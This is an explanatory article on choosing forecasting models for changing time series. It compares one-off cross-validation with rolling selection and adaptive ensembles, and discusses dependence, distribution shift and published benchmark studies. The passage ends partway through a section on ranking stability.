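# Rolling model selection and adaptive ensembles for changing time series, compared with one-off cross-validation

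## The forecasting problem and the two ways of choosing a model

A time series is a sequence of measurements in order of time, such as the monthly sales of a shop, the hourly demand for electricity or the quarterly rate of inflation. Forecasters predict its next values from past ones, and they usually have several methods to choose from. Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting*, describe methods ranging from exponential smoothing (an average of past values in which older values count for less) to neural networks, and note that the older, simple methods are still useful. A forecaster can compare the methods once on past data, usually by cross-validation (repeated tests on data that the fitting did not use), and keep the best one. Or the forecaster can keep comparing them as new errors arrive, and switch between methods or adjust their weights accordingly. The second approach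 can adapt when the series changes, but it can also react to chance errors, and much of the difficulty is in distinguishing the two.

### Forecasts, losses and the loss gap

A forecast's origin is the date when the forecaster makes it, using only data available by then. Its horizon is how many periods after the origin it refers to, so a forecast of August sales made at the end of May has a horizon of three months. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, write a forecast as ŷₜ₊ₕ = g(Xₜ, θ), where t is the origin, h is the horizon and Xₜ is everything known at t. The function g is the form of the model, such as a straight line, and θ is the set of numbers found by fitting the model, such as the line's slope.

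A loss is the numerical penalty for a forecast error. With squared error, a forecast of 103 for an outcome of 100 has a loss of 9, and an error of 4 has sixteen times the loss of an error of 1. The candidate pool is the fixed set of models available to the forecaster, who either picks one or averages them all. The loss gap between two models is the loss of one minus the loss of the other on the same observation or over the same period.

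Han, Huang and Wang (2024), in *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift*, write Lₜ(f) for the average loss of model f over everything the process could produce at time t. They define the gap between two models as Δₜ = Lₜ(f₁) − Lₜ(f₂). A forecaster needs only the sign of Δₜ to choose between the models, and the second is better if Δₜ is positive. But the forecaster can't observe Δₜ and has only past realised losses, which are noisy.

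A small invented example shows the trouble. Models A and B have each forecast the same series one month ahead for a year, with these squared errors:

| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Loss gap (A − B) | −2 | −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |

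A has a slightly lower mean loss over the twelve months (2.25 against 2.33), but B has a much lower one over the last four (1.75 against 4.25). The choice of model for month 13 depends on whether those four months reflect noise or a change. If they reflect noise, the whole year is the better guide, and A is slightly better. If something changed after month 8, the losses from the first eight months come from conditions that no longer exist, and B is clearly the better choice.

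### Dependence and distribution shift

Machine learning typically assumes that data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), as *Evaluation for Regression Analyses on Evolving Data Streams* (2025) notes. "Independent" means that one observation carries no information about another, and "identically distributed" means that every observation comes from the same probability distribution. Rolls of a die meet both conditions, but time series usually violate one or both.

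If the twelve loss gaps above were i.i.d., every ordering of them would be equally likely, and the four positive ones would fill the last four places with probability 1/495. That looks suspicious, even allowing for the pattern having been noticed after the fact. It is evidence against the i.i.d. assumption, but it does not show that the process changed, because dependence also produces runs of gaps with the same sign.

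Dependence can exist in a process that never changes. Suppose this month's temperature, measured as a departure from normal, equals 0.8 times last month's departure plus a fresh random term. Warm months then tend to follow warm months, though the rule stays the same. Such a series is stationary, which Duke University's *Stationarity and differencing* defines as having a mean, variance and autocorrelation (the correlation with its own earlier values) that stay constant over time. If model A forecasts poorly in warm spells, one long spell would give it four bad months in a row without any change in the process, and A would be the better model again once the spell ended.

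A non-stationary series does not always need a new forecasting model. In a random walk, each value is the last one plus a random step, yₜ₊₁ = yₜ + εₜ. The spread of possible values grows with time, so the series is not stationary, but the rule that generates it stays the same. Hewamalage and colleagues point out that when the steps average zero, the best possible forecast is the last observed value. A forecaster who chose that method once would lose no accuracy by keeping it.

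The other failure is distribution shift, in which the process that generates the data changes. Machine-learning researchers mostly call this "concept drift", and economists call it a "structural break" when the change is sudden. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (Webb, Hyde and colleagues, 2015) says that drift occurs between times t and u when Pₜ(X, Y) ≠ Pᵤ(X, Y), where X is the inputs and Y is the outcome. In forecasting, X usually includes past values of the series.

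Since P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X), the change can be in the inputs, P(X), in the relation between inputs and outcome, P(Y | X), or in both. A record-hot summer changes the inputs to an electricity demand model. If households buy air conditioners, the same temperature produces more demand, so the relation changes. Real cases are often harder to classify. *Model-Agnostic Online Certificate-Driven Calibration for Time Series Forecasting Under Distribution Shift* (2026) lists sensor replacement as a change in the inputs alone. But if the new sensor reads five degrees high, a recorded 25 now means an actual 20, so the relation between the recorded input and the outcome has changed too.

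*Learning under Concept Drift* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) reports that researchers also call a change in the inputs alone "virtual" drift, because it leaves the correct decision rule unchanged. But such a change can still alter which of two imperfect models is better. Suppose the outcome is y = u + v + ε, where u and v are unrelated inputs that average zero and ε is noise. One model uses only u, and the other uses only v. The first model's expected squared error is the variance of v plus that of the noise, while the second's is the variance of u plus that of the noise. If v becomes more variable than u, the second model becomes the more accurate one, even though the formula for y has not changed.

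In *Forecasting in the presence of instabilities*, Rossi (2019) concludes more generally from economic forecasting that breaks in a model's parameters are neither necessary nor sufficient for its forecasting performance to change. The example with u and v shows why they are not necessary. They are not sufficient to change a ranking either, since a break that adds the same amount to both models' losses leaves the gap between them unchanged. Rossi advises evaluating forecasting ability directly instead of testing the parameters for breaks.

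Shifts also differ in how long they take. An abrupt shift happens at a change-point, a date at which the process switches from one state to another. For slower shifts, *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) separates two patterns. In one, the old and new processes coexist for a while and observations increasingly come from the new one; in the other, a single process changes continuously. Here, "gradual" covers both. The boundary between abrupt and gradual shifts is a convention, and Webb and colleagues let the analyst set the longest duration that still counts as abrupt. For example, a change that takes two weeks is abrupt in monthly data and gradual in hourly data.

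In a recurring shift, an earlier state comes back. *Continuous Evolution Pool* (2025) concludes that a forecasting system must keep what it learned about old states so that it can reuse it when they return. The two sources disagree on whether seasonal changes count as recurring drift. *Continuous Evolution Pool* lists seasonal factors as a cause of it, while *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) reserves the term drift for unforeseeable change, and hotter summers and colder winters are foreseeable. Much depends on whether the model's inputs include the calendar, because a regular season is then part of one fixed rule, when it would otherwise look like a change of process.

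Suppose month 1 in the example is January and A fails every autumn. The right choice for month 13, another January, is then A, because its error in the first January was 1 and B's was 3. If B's advantage is permanent instead, the right choice is B. One year of errors is not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

### Choosing once, choosing repeatedly, and averaging

One-off selection means choosing a model once from past data and keeping it. A forecaster who did this at the end of month 8 would have chosen A, which had a mean loss of 1.25 compared with 2.63 for B. Over the next four months, the forecaster's total loss would have been 17, compared with 7 for B.

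Rolling selection means choosing the model again at each origin, from errors up to that origin. The length of the error record matters as much as the decision to keep choosing. For month 13, a rolling selector that averages all twelve months still picks A, while one that averages the last four picks B. Rolling selection is different from rolling-origin evaluation, also called time-series cross-validation, which tests a model at a series of successive origins, each time with only earlier data. A forecaster who runs such a test, picks the winner and never revisits the choice has made a one-off selection.

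An adaptive ensemble takes a weighted average of the candidate models' forecasts instead of selecting one model, and the forecaster updates the weights after observing new forecast errors. If model A forecasts 100 and model B forecasts 110, equal weights give 105, and shifting to 30% on A and 70% on B gives 107. The natural benchmark is an average with fixed equal weights.

How well an average of A and B would have done cannot be worked out from the losses in the table. In month 10 the losses were 5 and 1, so the two forecasts missed by 2.24 and 1. If both were too high, the equal-weight average had a loss of 2.62. If they missed on opposite sides, its loss was 0.38, less than either model's. This arithmetic shows why, as Petropoulos and colleagues remark, combinations are more valuable when the methods are diverse and their errors are not highly correlated.

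Choosing a model repeatedly is worthwhile only if the models' rankings change over time, and there is decent evidence that they do. In *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction*, Capponi, Huang and colleagues (2025) forecast the returns of 17 US industry portfolios (groups of stocks) from 1990 to 2016. They compared a linear model fitted to the latest 64 months, a random forest (an average of many decision trees) fitted to the same 64 months, and a random forest fitted to the whole history. The best model varied from year to year. During each of the three recessions, the linear model beat the full-history forest in more than half of the industries. Some of the yearly variation must be luck, since a year of returns is a small sample. Industries also fall together in a recession, so they are not 17 separate tests. Still, the same reversal in three separate recessions is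 hard to explain by luck alone.

If the better model changed at random every month, last month's best model would be no guide to next month's, and rolling selection would only add noise. Granziera and Sekhposyan (2019), in *Predicting Relative Forecasting Performance*, start from the observation that relative performance changes over time, then ask whether the change is predictable and whether a forecaster can exploit it. Every rolling method relies on the answer to both being yes, because one model must stay ahead long enough for past errors to reveal its lead and for later forecasts to benefit from it.

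### Training, comparing and refitting

Forecasters easily confuse three decisions: how much data to train on, how many past errors to use when comparing models, and how often to refit them.

The training window is the past data on which the forecaster fits a model's parameters. A longer window makes the estimates more stable but includes older data, which may reflect outdated conditions. Capponi and colleagues give the example of an asset manager who fitted a model in mid-1990 to the previous five years. The oil shock of August 1990 made those years a poor guide, and there were still few later observations to replace them. A forecaster can adapt the window without choosing between models. The procedure in *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (2026) compares longer stretches of history with shorter ones and keeps the longest whose losses are not too much worse.

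The selection window is the stretch of past forecast errors on which the forecaster compares models. It need not be the same length as the training window, because the two serve different purposes. An experiment by Han and colleagues on apartment prices in Dubai set them separately. They fitted two tree-based methods, random forests and XGBoost, on training windows of 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 months, which gave ten candidate models. The data covered only 192 months, so the longest window used all available history. Each month a selection rule picked one candidate based on errors on separate validation data, and the simple rules in the comparison used selection windows from the same list of lengths. A model with 64 months of training data could therefore be chosen based on its last four months of errors.

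Refitting a model, in the notation above, changes its parameters θ but keeps the chosen form g. Spiliotis and Petropoulos (2024), in *On the update frequency of univariate forecasting models*, varied the two separately on large sets of monthly and daily series, from renewing both form and parameters at every review to updating nothing. Intermediate schemes, which re-estimated some parameters without necessarily choosing the form again, were about as accurate as full renewal or better, and needed much less computation. Selection can also be repeated without refitting. AutoGluon's *TimeSeriesPredictor.update*, an experimental function in a forecasting library, scores all models again on new data and recomputes the ensemble weights, but leaves the underlying models unchanged.

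The decisions affect one another. Suppose the forecaster refits A at the end of month 12 on recent data only. The mean loss of 4.25 over the last four months comes from earlier fits of A, and the new fit has no forecast losses yet. If A failed because its parameters were out of date, the refit may already have fixed the problem, making a switch to B unnecessary. If A has the wrong form for the new conditions, refitting it will not help.

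## How cross-validation selects a model, and what it assumes

Cross-validation uses past data to estimate a model's loss on future data. The forecaster fits each candidate to some of the data, measures its loss on other data, repeats this over several splits and averages the results. The forecaster then selects the candidate with the lowest average loss and normally refits it to all the data before using it. The same routine can choose a setting within a model or the length of its training window. Variants of cross-validation differ in which data they use for training and testing, and this determines what the average loss estimates.

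### Ways to split a series

Most variants start by turning the series into a table. To forecast one month ahead from the last three values, the forecaster makes one row per month, with yₜ₋₁, yₜ₋₂ and yₜ₋₃ as inputs and yₜ as the target. Suppose this gives 100 rows.

In k-fold cross-validation, the forecaster shuffles the rows and splits them into k equal groups, called folds. With 100 rows and k = 10, the forecaster fits each candidate model ten times, each time training on 90 rows and testing on the other ten. Every row is a test row once, so the average covers 100 errors. Almost every test row has close neighbours in time in the training set, some earlier and some later.

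Blocked cross-validation doesn't shuffle the rows. Rows 1 to 10 form the first fold, rows 11 to 20 the second, and so on. The average still covers 100 errors, but now only the rows at the edges of a fold have training rows right beside them.

A gap on each side of the test rows removes those neighbours too. *hv-Block Cross Validation is not a BIBD* (Zheng, 2019) defines the hv-block scheme as a test block of 2v + 1 consecutive rows with h discarded rows on each side. With h = 5 and v = 2, the model trains on the 85 rows at least six steps from the test block (slightly more than 85 near the ends of the series) and is tested on the five rows in the block. The block moves along one row at a time, and the scores are averaged over all 96 positions. The h-block scheme is the special case v = 0, with a single test row. Because the blocks overlap, a row in the middle of the series counts five times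 in the average and the last row counts only once, which is a drawback for a forecaster who cares most about the present.

A simpler method, the holdout, trains each candidate on the first 70 rows, tests it on the last 30, and averages those 30 errors. A repeated holdout does this from several randomly chosen origins, training on a stretch of data before each origin and testing on a shorter stretch after it.

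Rolling-origin evaluation moves the split between training and test rows forward through time. The model trains on rows 1 to 10 and is tested on rows 11 to 20, then trains on rows 1 to 20 and is tested on rows 21 to 30, and so on to the end of the series. The nine fits produce 90 errors, which the forecaster averages. In a sliding version, the forecaster drops the oldest block at each step to keep the training window the same length.

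| Scheme (100 rows) | Rows that train each fit | Rows that test each fit | Fits | Training rows from after the test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled 10-fold | 90, scattered | 10, scattered | 10 | Yes, next to most test rows |
| Blocked 10-fold | 90, outside the block | 10 in a row | 10 | Yes, next to block edges |
| hv-block (h = 5, v = 2) | About 85 | 5 in a row | 96 | Yes, at least six steps away |
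| Holdout | First 70 | Last 30 | 1 | No |
| Rolling origin, growing window | All earlier rows, 10 to 90 | Next 10 | 9 | No |

### What time order costs

Keeping training data before test data has a price, and Li (2026), in *The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation*, works it out exactly. Let α be the smallest share of the sample that any fit trains on, and β the share that serves as test data at some point. Let Λ be the largest share that any fit takes from after its earliest test row. Then every possible scheme satisfies

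α + β ≤ 1 + Λ.

If no training data comes from the future, Λ is zero and the two shares add up to at most 1. The training rows for the earliest test row must all come before it, and every other test row comes after it, so these training rows and the test rows are separate parts of the same 100 rows. The shares are 0.7 and 0.3 for the holdout above, and 0.1 and 0.9 for the rolling-origin scheme. Blocked ten-fold cross-validation has shares of 0.9 and 1, which add up to 1.9, but the fold that tests the first ten rows has to train on the 90 later ones.

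A small test share makes the comparison noisy. If the losses are stationary, the variance of their average is roughly inversely proportional to the test share β, so testing on a fifth of the sample instead of all of it multiplies the standard error by √5, or about 2.2. In a simulation by Li, the standard error was 0.012 for five contiguous folds and 0.028 for a holdout of the last 20%, close to the predicted ratio. Cross-validation's main practical advantage is that it compares the candidates on many test points from many periods, so one odd quarter is less likely to determine which model is selected.

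A small training share causes a different problem, a bias towards simple models. The first fit in the rolling-origin scheme has ten rows, and complex models usually need more data than simple ones to do well. Including the early origins in the average therefore favours simple models, even if a complex one would do better with all 100 rows. Dropping the first few origins reduces this bias but leaves fewer test errors to average.

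A one-off choice is also easy to document. The forecaster can record the candidates, splits and average losses in one table, and anyone with the data can rerun the comparison. However, the winner's average loss is too low to serve as a forecast of its future loss, because the lowest of many noisy averages is low partly by luck. According to Li, choosing the best of N candidates can make the result look better than it should by up to about √(2 ln N) standard errors, or 2.8 for 50 candidates. To estimate future loss fairly, the forecaster needs a final stretch of data that was not used in the choice.

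### Why dependence need not ruin k-fold

*Series-wise Cross-validation for Global Time Series Forecasting* (2026) describes a widely held view that test observations should be more recent than training ones, which rules out shuffled folds. Hourly solar power, the subject of *Explainable AI for Solar PV Power Forecasting* (2026), illustrates the reason for this view. Two o'clock and three o'clock on the same afternoon usually have similar cloud cover. If one is in the training set and the other in the test set, a model can score well by memorizing that afternoon's conditions, which doesn't help it forecast tomorrow's power.

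Li shows how large this error can be with data that are pure noise. The simulated series has 3,000 independent random returns, and the target at each date is the sum of the next 20, so neighbouring targets share 19 of their 20 terms. The model finds the training row whose inputs (four moving averages of past returns) are most similar to those of the test row, and copies its target. Nothing can predict these returns, so the true correlation between forecast and outcome is zero. Shuffled five-fold cross-validation gives a correlation of 0.318, while five contiguous blocks, which use just as much future data, give 0.004. When Li instead removes g rows on each side of every test row, the false correlation falls from 0.340 at g = 0 to 0.134 at g = 2 and 0.012 at g = 10. The false correlation comes from training rows close in time to the test row, and the amount of future data hardly matters.

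There is an important exception, and it covers a lot of ordinary forecasting. Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo (2018), in *A note on the validity of cross-validation for evaluating autoregressive time series*, show that standard k-fold is valid for purely autoregressive models with uncorrelated errors. "Purely autoregressive" means that the only inputs are past values of the series itself:

yₜ = g(yₜ₋₁, …, yₜ₋ₚ) + εₜ.

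The series should also be stationary, and the p lags should include all that matter.

Intuitively, dependence between rows is harmless if the inputs already account for it. Rows for May and June look alike because they share most of their lagged values, but the forecaster would know those values when making a real forecast. May's error, εₜ, is the only part of its outcome that the inputs cannot predict. If June's error is uncorrelated with May's, training on June's row provides little information about May's error. In Li's simulation the errors overlap by construction, so this condition fails. It also tends to fail at horizons beyond one period, because three-month-ahead forecasts from neighbouring origins miss the same unexpected events.

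Only some models in a candidate pool meet the condition that errors be uncorrelated. If the correct model has three lags, a five-lag model includes it as a special case, so its errors can be uncorrelated. A one-lag model leaves out structure that then shows up in its errors, and its cross-validated loss may come out too low. So k-fold is more trustworthy for catching a model that is too flexible than one that is too simple. *CVar {forecast}*, by Caceres and Hyndman, documents an R function that cross-validates an autoregressive model and applies a Ljung–Box test for leftover correlation in the errors. A forecaster can run that check on each candidate before trusting the ranking.

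Even uncorrelated errors leave a small bias in short series, as Lusompa (2025) shows in *A Note on the Finite Sample Bias in Time Series Cross-Validation*. Write the target as yₜ = μₜ + εₜ, where μₜ is the predictable part, and let μ̃ₜ be the forecast from a model fitted without row t. The expected squared test error is then

σ² + E(μₜ − μ̃ₜ)² − 2E(μ̃ₜεₜ).

The first term, the variance of the noise, is the same for every model. The forecaster wants to compare models by the second. The third should be zero, but in a time series it generally isn't. For example, if yₜ = ρyₜ₋₁ + εₜ, then row t + 1 has yₜ as its input, and yₜ contains εₜ. So εₜ still affects the training data when row t is left out, and the fitted slope depends slightly on it. The third term can differ between candidates, so it can change their ranking.

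Lusompa's argument is algebraic and does not measure the size of the bias, which disappears as the series grows. Simulations suggest that the bias is usually tolerable. Bergmeir and co-authors generated 1,000 stationary series of 200 values from each of three processes. They found that k-fold cross-validation estimated a model's loss more accurately than a single holdout, provided the model was correctly specified. The theoretical objection is correct, but the noise in a holdout estimate seems to cause more error than the bias does.

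When errors are correlated, the standard fix is to leave a gap between the training and test rows. For bounded losses, Li proves that the bias from training on later data is at most 2M times a coefficient of dependence, where M is the largest possible loss and the coefficient measures how strongly the series up to the test row is related to values beyond the gap. If this dependence fades quickly, a short gap is enough. With shuffled folds, however, gaps remove much of the training data. If ten scattered rows out of 100 are used for testing and the five neighbours on each side of them are discarded, only about 30 rows remain for training.

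It is less clear whether gap schemes find the best model as data accumulate. Racine (2000), in *Consistent cross-validatory model-selection for dependent data*, showed that h-block is not consistent, meaning that its chance of choosing the best model does not approach 1 as the series grows. It still sometimes chooses a model that is too large. When nearly all the data are used for training, a needless parameter adds very little error, about as much as the noise in the comparison, so the larger model can still score better by chance. Racine proposed hv-block to fix this, with test blocks that grow faster than the training set. But the argument for its consistency assumed that every pair of observations appears together in test blocks equally often. Zheng showed that this is false, so in 2019 it was still not known whether hv-block is consistent. Of 64 later papers that Zheng checked, ten had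 repeated the mistake and none had pointed it out. The problem matters less for forecasting, because a model with one needless parameter forecasts almost as well as the right one.

### Distribution shift is a different problem

A gap of any length does not help if the process itself changes. Suppose it changes after row 80 of the 100. When shuffled ten-fold cross-validation tests a model on one of the last 20 rows, about 17 of the other 19 are in the training set. The model has already been trained on data from the new conditions, so the test cannot show how well it would have forecast when they began. Li notes that this can happen even with independent observations. The dependence coefficient is then zero and the proof about gaps still holds, but the test no longer resembles how the forecaster will use the model.

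Rolling-origin evaluation fixes this part of the problem. At the origin after row 80, every candidate has been fitted only to data from the old process, so its errors on the next rows show how much the change worsens its forecasts. For non-stationary series, testing forward in time is the only approach that is safe in general.

It still gives old and recent errors equal weight. In the scheme with ten-row blocks, 70 of the 90 test errors come from before the change, so they carry 78% of the weight in a plain average. The losses of models A and B in the previous section could come from such an evaluation, and their plain average favours A despite B's recent lead. Keeping A on that basis would still be one-off selection, even though every test came after its training data.

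The evaluation estimates the average loss gap Δₛ over past origins s, while the forecaster needs the gap Δ at the next date. In a stationary process the two have the same expected value, so more origins always help. After a shift they can differ, even in sign, and adding old origins then reduces the noise in the estimate without correcting its bias.

A holdout at the end of the series uses only recent data, so its error estimate is closer to the error to expect next, but it averages fewer errors. It also depends on a single period, so a model selected in a rising stock market may be a poor choice for a falling one. Another option is to weight the forecast origins unequally. *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability* (2025) covers a weighted form of rolling validation and points to numerical examples in which it selected models better than traditional cross-validation.

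### How accurately the schemes estimate a loss

Vitor Cerqueira and co-authors ran the largest comparisons of these schemes, studying loss estimation and model selection separately. Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič (2019), in *Evaluating time series forecasting models*, used 62 real series, mostly a few thousand observations long, at half-hourly, hourly or daily frequency. Half were stationary according to a statistical test, and half were non-stationary. The researchers used eleven schemes to estimate the loss of a rule-based regression model from the first 70% of each series. They then refitted the model to that whole 70%, measured its actual loss on the last 30%, and ranked the schemes by how close their estimates were to the actual loss. They repeated the comparison on 1,000 simulated series of 200 values from each of three stationary processes.

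On the simulated data, the cross-validation variants generally beat the single holdout, in line with the work of Bergmeir and co-authors. Rolling-origin schemes were the most accurate for one process and the least accurate for another, and for the third, all the schemes were about equally accurate.

On the real series, by contrast, the repeated holdout and the single holdout had the best average ranks overall. In the stationary half of the series, shuffled k-fold ranked first and the repeated holdout second. In the non-stationary half, the two holdouts ranked best and shuffled k-fold was among the worst. Cross-validation tended to underestimate the eventual loss, while the time-ordered schemes tended to overestimate it.

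The design favours the holdout because the holdout estimate and the true loss were measured in the same way. In both cases, the researchers trained a model once and tested it on later data without refitting, with the holdout using the first 70% of the available data for training and the remaining 30% for testing. A forecaster who refits every week would need to estimate a different loss. But the design is realistic for someone who chooses a model once and leaves it alone, and that person can fairly expect k-fold to underestimate future loss.

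### How well they choose

Cross-validation can select a good model even when it estimates the loss poorly. If shuffling the data makes every candidate look 10% better than it is, the ranking does not change. The ranking changes only if some candidates benefit more than others. For example, when targets overlap, shuffling gives a larger benefit to a model that predicts by copying the nearest neighbour.

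Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares (2021), in *Model Selection for Time Series Forecasting*, tested how often ten selection schemes pick the best forecasting model, using 3,111 real series. Of these, 2,937 were daily series from the M4 forecasting competition with at least 500 observations. Each scheme chose one of 50 autoregressive models using the first 70% of a series, and the best model was the one that forecast the last 30% most accurately, one step ahead. The schemes picked that model only 7% to 10% of the time, compared with 2% for a random pick.

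The wrong choices cost little. Measured by root mean squared error (the square root of the average squared error), the chosen model was typically 0.28% to 0.58% worse than the best of the 50:

| Scheme | Best model found | Typical excess error |
|---|---|---|
| Rolling origin, growing window | 9% | 0.28% |
| Blocked 10-fold | 10% | 0.29% |
| hv-blocked 10-fold | 10% | 0.30% |
| Shuffled 10-fold | 9% | 0.32% |
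| Repeated holdout | 8% | 0.35% |
| Single holdout | 7% | 0.58% |

Shuffled k-fold was only 0.04 percentage points behind the best scheme for selecting models here, although it had been the worst at estimating losses in a 174-series version of the earlier study. Repeated holdout, which estimated losses best on the real series, was slightly worse than k-fold at selecting models. Cerqueira and colleagues conclude that the differences are negligible except for the single holdout, which they would avoid unless the series is long.

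On the 371 series with fewer than 1,000 observations, the typical excess error rose to between 1.19% and 2.25%. The researchers suggest dropping the earliest rolling origins for short series, but their evidence is mixed. Dropping these origins lowered the excess from 1.44% to 1.30% when they combined the folds by averaging the models' ranks, but made no difference (1.39% either way) when they averaged errors, the usual method.

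An excess of 0.28% is tiny, equivalent to an error of 100.28 where the best model would have had 100. For a long series and a similar pool, a forecaster has little reason to worry about which sensible scheme to use, and even a perfect way of picking one model and keeping it would typically gain only that 0.28%. The small excess is weaker evidence that the schemes are skilful, because many of the 50 candidates were the same algorithm with different settings. Several were probably near-ties on most series, so choosing the second or fifth best would add almost no error. The study does not compare the losses with those from a random pick, which would help to show how much of the result comes from good selection and how much from the similarity of the candidates.

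The typical figure also doesn't show the bad cases. Cerqueira and colleagues call it an average but describe it as a median, which would barely change if a minority of choices were very poor. They report that every scheme had large losses on some series. They also trained each model on a single series, so the result may not apply to global models, which train on many series together. *Series-wise Cross-validation for Global Time Series Forecasting* found no earlier comparisons for global models.

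The 0.28% loss is relative to the single model that performed best over the whole test period. If one model was best in the first half of that period and another in the second, switching between them at the right time could beat this benchmark, and so could averaging several models. Better one-off selection could therefore gain little, but the 0.28% figure doesn't limit what rolling selection or an adaptive ensemble could gain.

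## Choosing one model from its recent errors

In its simplest form, rolling selection works like this:

1. Forecast with every candidate, including those not in use, and store the forecasts.
2. When an outcome arrives, compute each candidate's loss on its forecast for that date.
3. Average each candidate's last W losses, where W is the length of the selection window.
4. Use the forecast of the candidate with the lowest average.
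5. Move to the next origin and repeat.

The first step is easy to neglect, but a forecaster who runs only the chosen model has no new errors for the others and can't tell when one of them becomes more accurate.

The forecaster can discount older losses instead of dropping them after W periods. Each candidate's running score is Sₜ = δSₜ₋₁ + (1 − δ)Lₜ, where Lₜ is its latest loss and δ is a number between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.9, the latest loss has a weight of 0.1, the one before it 0.09, and so on. If the losses are independent, this score is about as noisy as a plain average of 19 losses.

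### Horizon, delay and ties

A model that forecasts well one month ahead may do badly a year ahead, so it seems natural to compare models on errors at the horizon of interest, although these errors arrive with a delay. At origin t, the newest h-step error comes from a forecast made at t − h. For example, a forecaster choosing a model for 12-month-ahead forecasts at the end of December 2025 can only use errors from forecasts made up to the end of December 2024. If a model has been refitted since then, its errors are even less relevant.

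Fildes and Petropoulos (2015), in *Simple versus complex selection rules for forecasting many time series*, tested whether matching the horizon is worth this cost. They used 998 monthly series from the M3 forecasting competition, each cut to 126 months, and 12 standard methods. These ranged from repeating the last observed value to exponential smoothing and Theta, a method that averages a trend line with a smoothed forecast. From month 90 to month 108, they selected a method for each series at every origin, using all the errors since month 48, and forecast the next 18 months. They compared four selection rules:

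- **In-sample fit:** the method that best fits the data already used to estimate it.
- **One-step error:** the method with the lowest error one month ahead, used for all horizons.
- **Matched horizon:** for each horizon, the method with the lowest past error at that horizon.
- **All horizons:** the method with the lowest error averaged over horizons of 1 to 18 months, used for all of them.

Choosing a model by in-sample fit did worst. Choosing by average error over all horizons generally did best, ahead of using only errors at the horizon being forecast. A likely reason is that it uses more data. At month 90, each method had 42 known errors at one month ahead and 25 at 18 months ahead, but 603 over all horizons together. Those 603 errors overlap heavily, so they contain much less information than 603 independent ones, but their average is still less noisy than the average at a single horizon.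 For seasonal series, however, matching the horizon gave the lowest error.

Poler and Mula (2011), in *Forecasting model selection through out-of-sample rolling horizon weighted errors*, score each model by a weighted sum of its past errors at all horizons. Each error's weight is the product of one factor for its horizon and another for its age, and the forecaster can also raise the errors to a power to penalise large ones more. On the 1,428 monthly M3 series, they used this score to choose between only two simple models, a moving average and a seasonal decomposition. The average percentage error was 13.31%, compared with 13.85% for Theta, the best of the competition's entries. Choosing by the one-step error alone would have ranked 17th.

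That result is surprisingly good for a pool of two simple models, but it may overstate the method's accuracy. Poler and Mula set the weights by minimising the error over the final 18 values of each series, and they do not make clear whether the 13.31% comes from those same values. If it does, the weights were tuned on values a real forecaster would not yet have, and this tuning explains part of the gap between that score and the one-step rule's.

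Near-ties are common, and models can, rarely, tie exactly, for example when both forecast zero sales of a slow-moving product. A simple convention is to keep the current model unless another model's recent error is lower by more than a set margin, which also limits how often the forecaster switches.

### How often recent errors pick the wrong model

Since the choice depends only on the loss gap, whatever the models' losses have in common cancels. To see how much that is, write the outcome as y = μ + ε again, the predictable part plus a shock. If two models forecast f₁ and f₂, their loss gap under squared error is

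(y − f₁)² − (y − f₂)² = (μ − f₁)² − (μ − f₂)² + 2ε(f₂ − f₁).

Both losses contain ε², so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Suppose μ is 100, the models forecast 101 and 102, and the shock is +10 or −10 with equal probability. The first model's loss is then 81 or 121, and the second's is 64 or 144. The gap is 17 or −23, which averages −3, so the first model is better on average. The last term moves the gap by 20 in either direction, almost seven times the size of its mean. That term is proportional to the difference between the forecasts, so similar models have a less noisy gap, though the average gap is usually smaller too.

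The cancellation works only if the forecaster compares the models on the same dates. If one model was added in spring and the other's average error includes a winter of large shocks, the newer model will look better than it is.

The chance of a wrong choice is easy to calculate in a simple case. Let each gap be the worse model's loss minus the better one's, and suppose the gaps are independent and normally distributed with mean m and standard deviation s. Their average over W periods is also normal, with mean m and standard deviation s/√W. The forecaster picks the worse model if this average is negative, which has probability

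P(wrong choice) = Φ(−m√W / s),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The result depends only on W and on the ratio m/s, which was 0.15 in the example above.

| m/s | W = 4 | W = 12 | W = 36 | W = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 42% | 36% | 27% | 16% |
| 0.25 | 31% | 19% | 7% | 0.6% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 4% | 0.1% | Almost 0% |

With a ratio of 0.1, choosing a model from a year of monthly errors is only modestly more reliable than tossing a coin. Reducing the chance of a wrong choice to 5% would take 271 errors, or more than 22 years of monthly data.

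Choosing the wrong one of two similar models adds little loss. The expected extra loss is m multiplied by the probability of choosing wrongly. For any value of m, this product is at most about 0.17s/√W, or 0.05s with 12 errors. Wrong choices are frequent when m is very small, but each adds little loss, and they become rare as m grows.

Real data are usually less favourable than the formula implies. If each gap has a correlation of 0.5 with the one before and the correlation fades geometrically, 12 gaps contain only about as much information as four or five independent ones. Errors at long horizons are especially prone to such correlation. A larger pool also gives more models a chance to lead by luck.

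The formula also assumes that m stays the same while the errors accumulate and while the forecaster relies on them. Suppose the two models suddenly swap places, so that the expected gap changes from m to −m. The expected average over the window keeps its old sign until half the errors in the window are new, which takes six months when W = 12. A lead that lasts only five months therefore ends before the average can be expected to show it.

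### Stable and unstable rankings

Fildes and Petropoulos tested this condition. For each series, they measured how closely the ranking of the 12 methods at each origin matched their overall ranking, using only data from before the test period. A score of 1 means the ranking never changed, and the median score was 0.45. They called the 249 series with the highest scores, about a quarter of the total, stable and the other 749 unstable. For each of the 4,083 possible pools of two or more methods, they compared selecting one method for each series with taking the equal-weight average of the pool's forecasts.

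The table combines their figures for pools with high and low error correlations. It shows the share of pools in which selection had a lower typical error than the equal-weight average:

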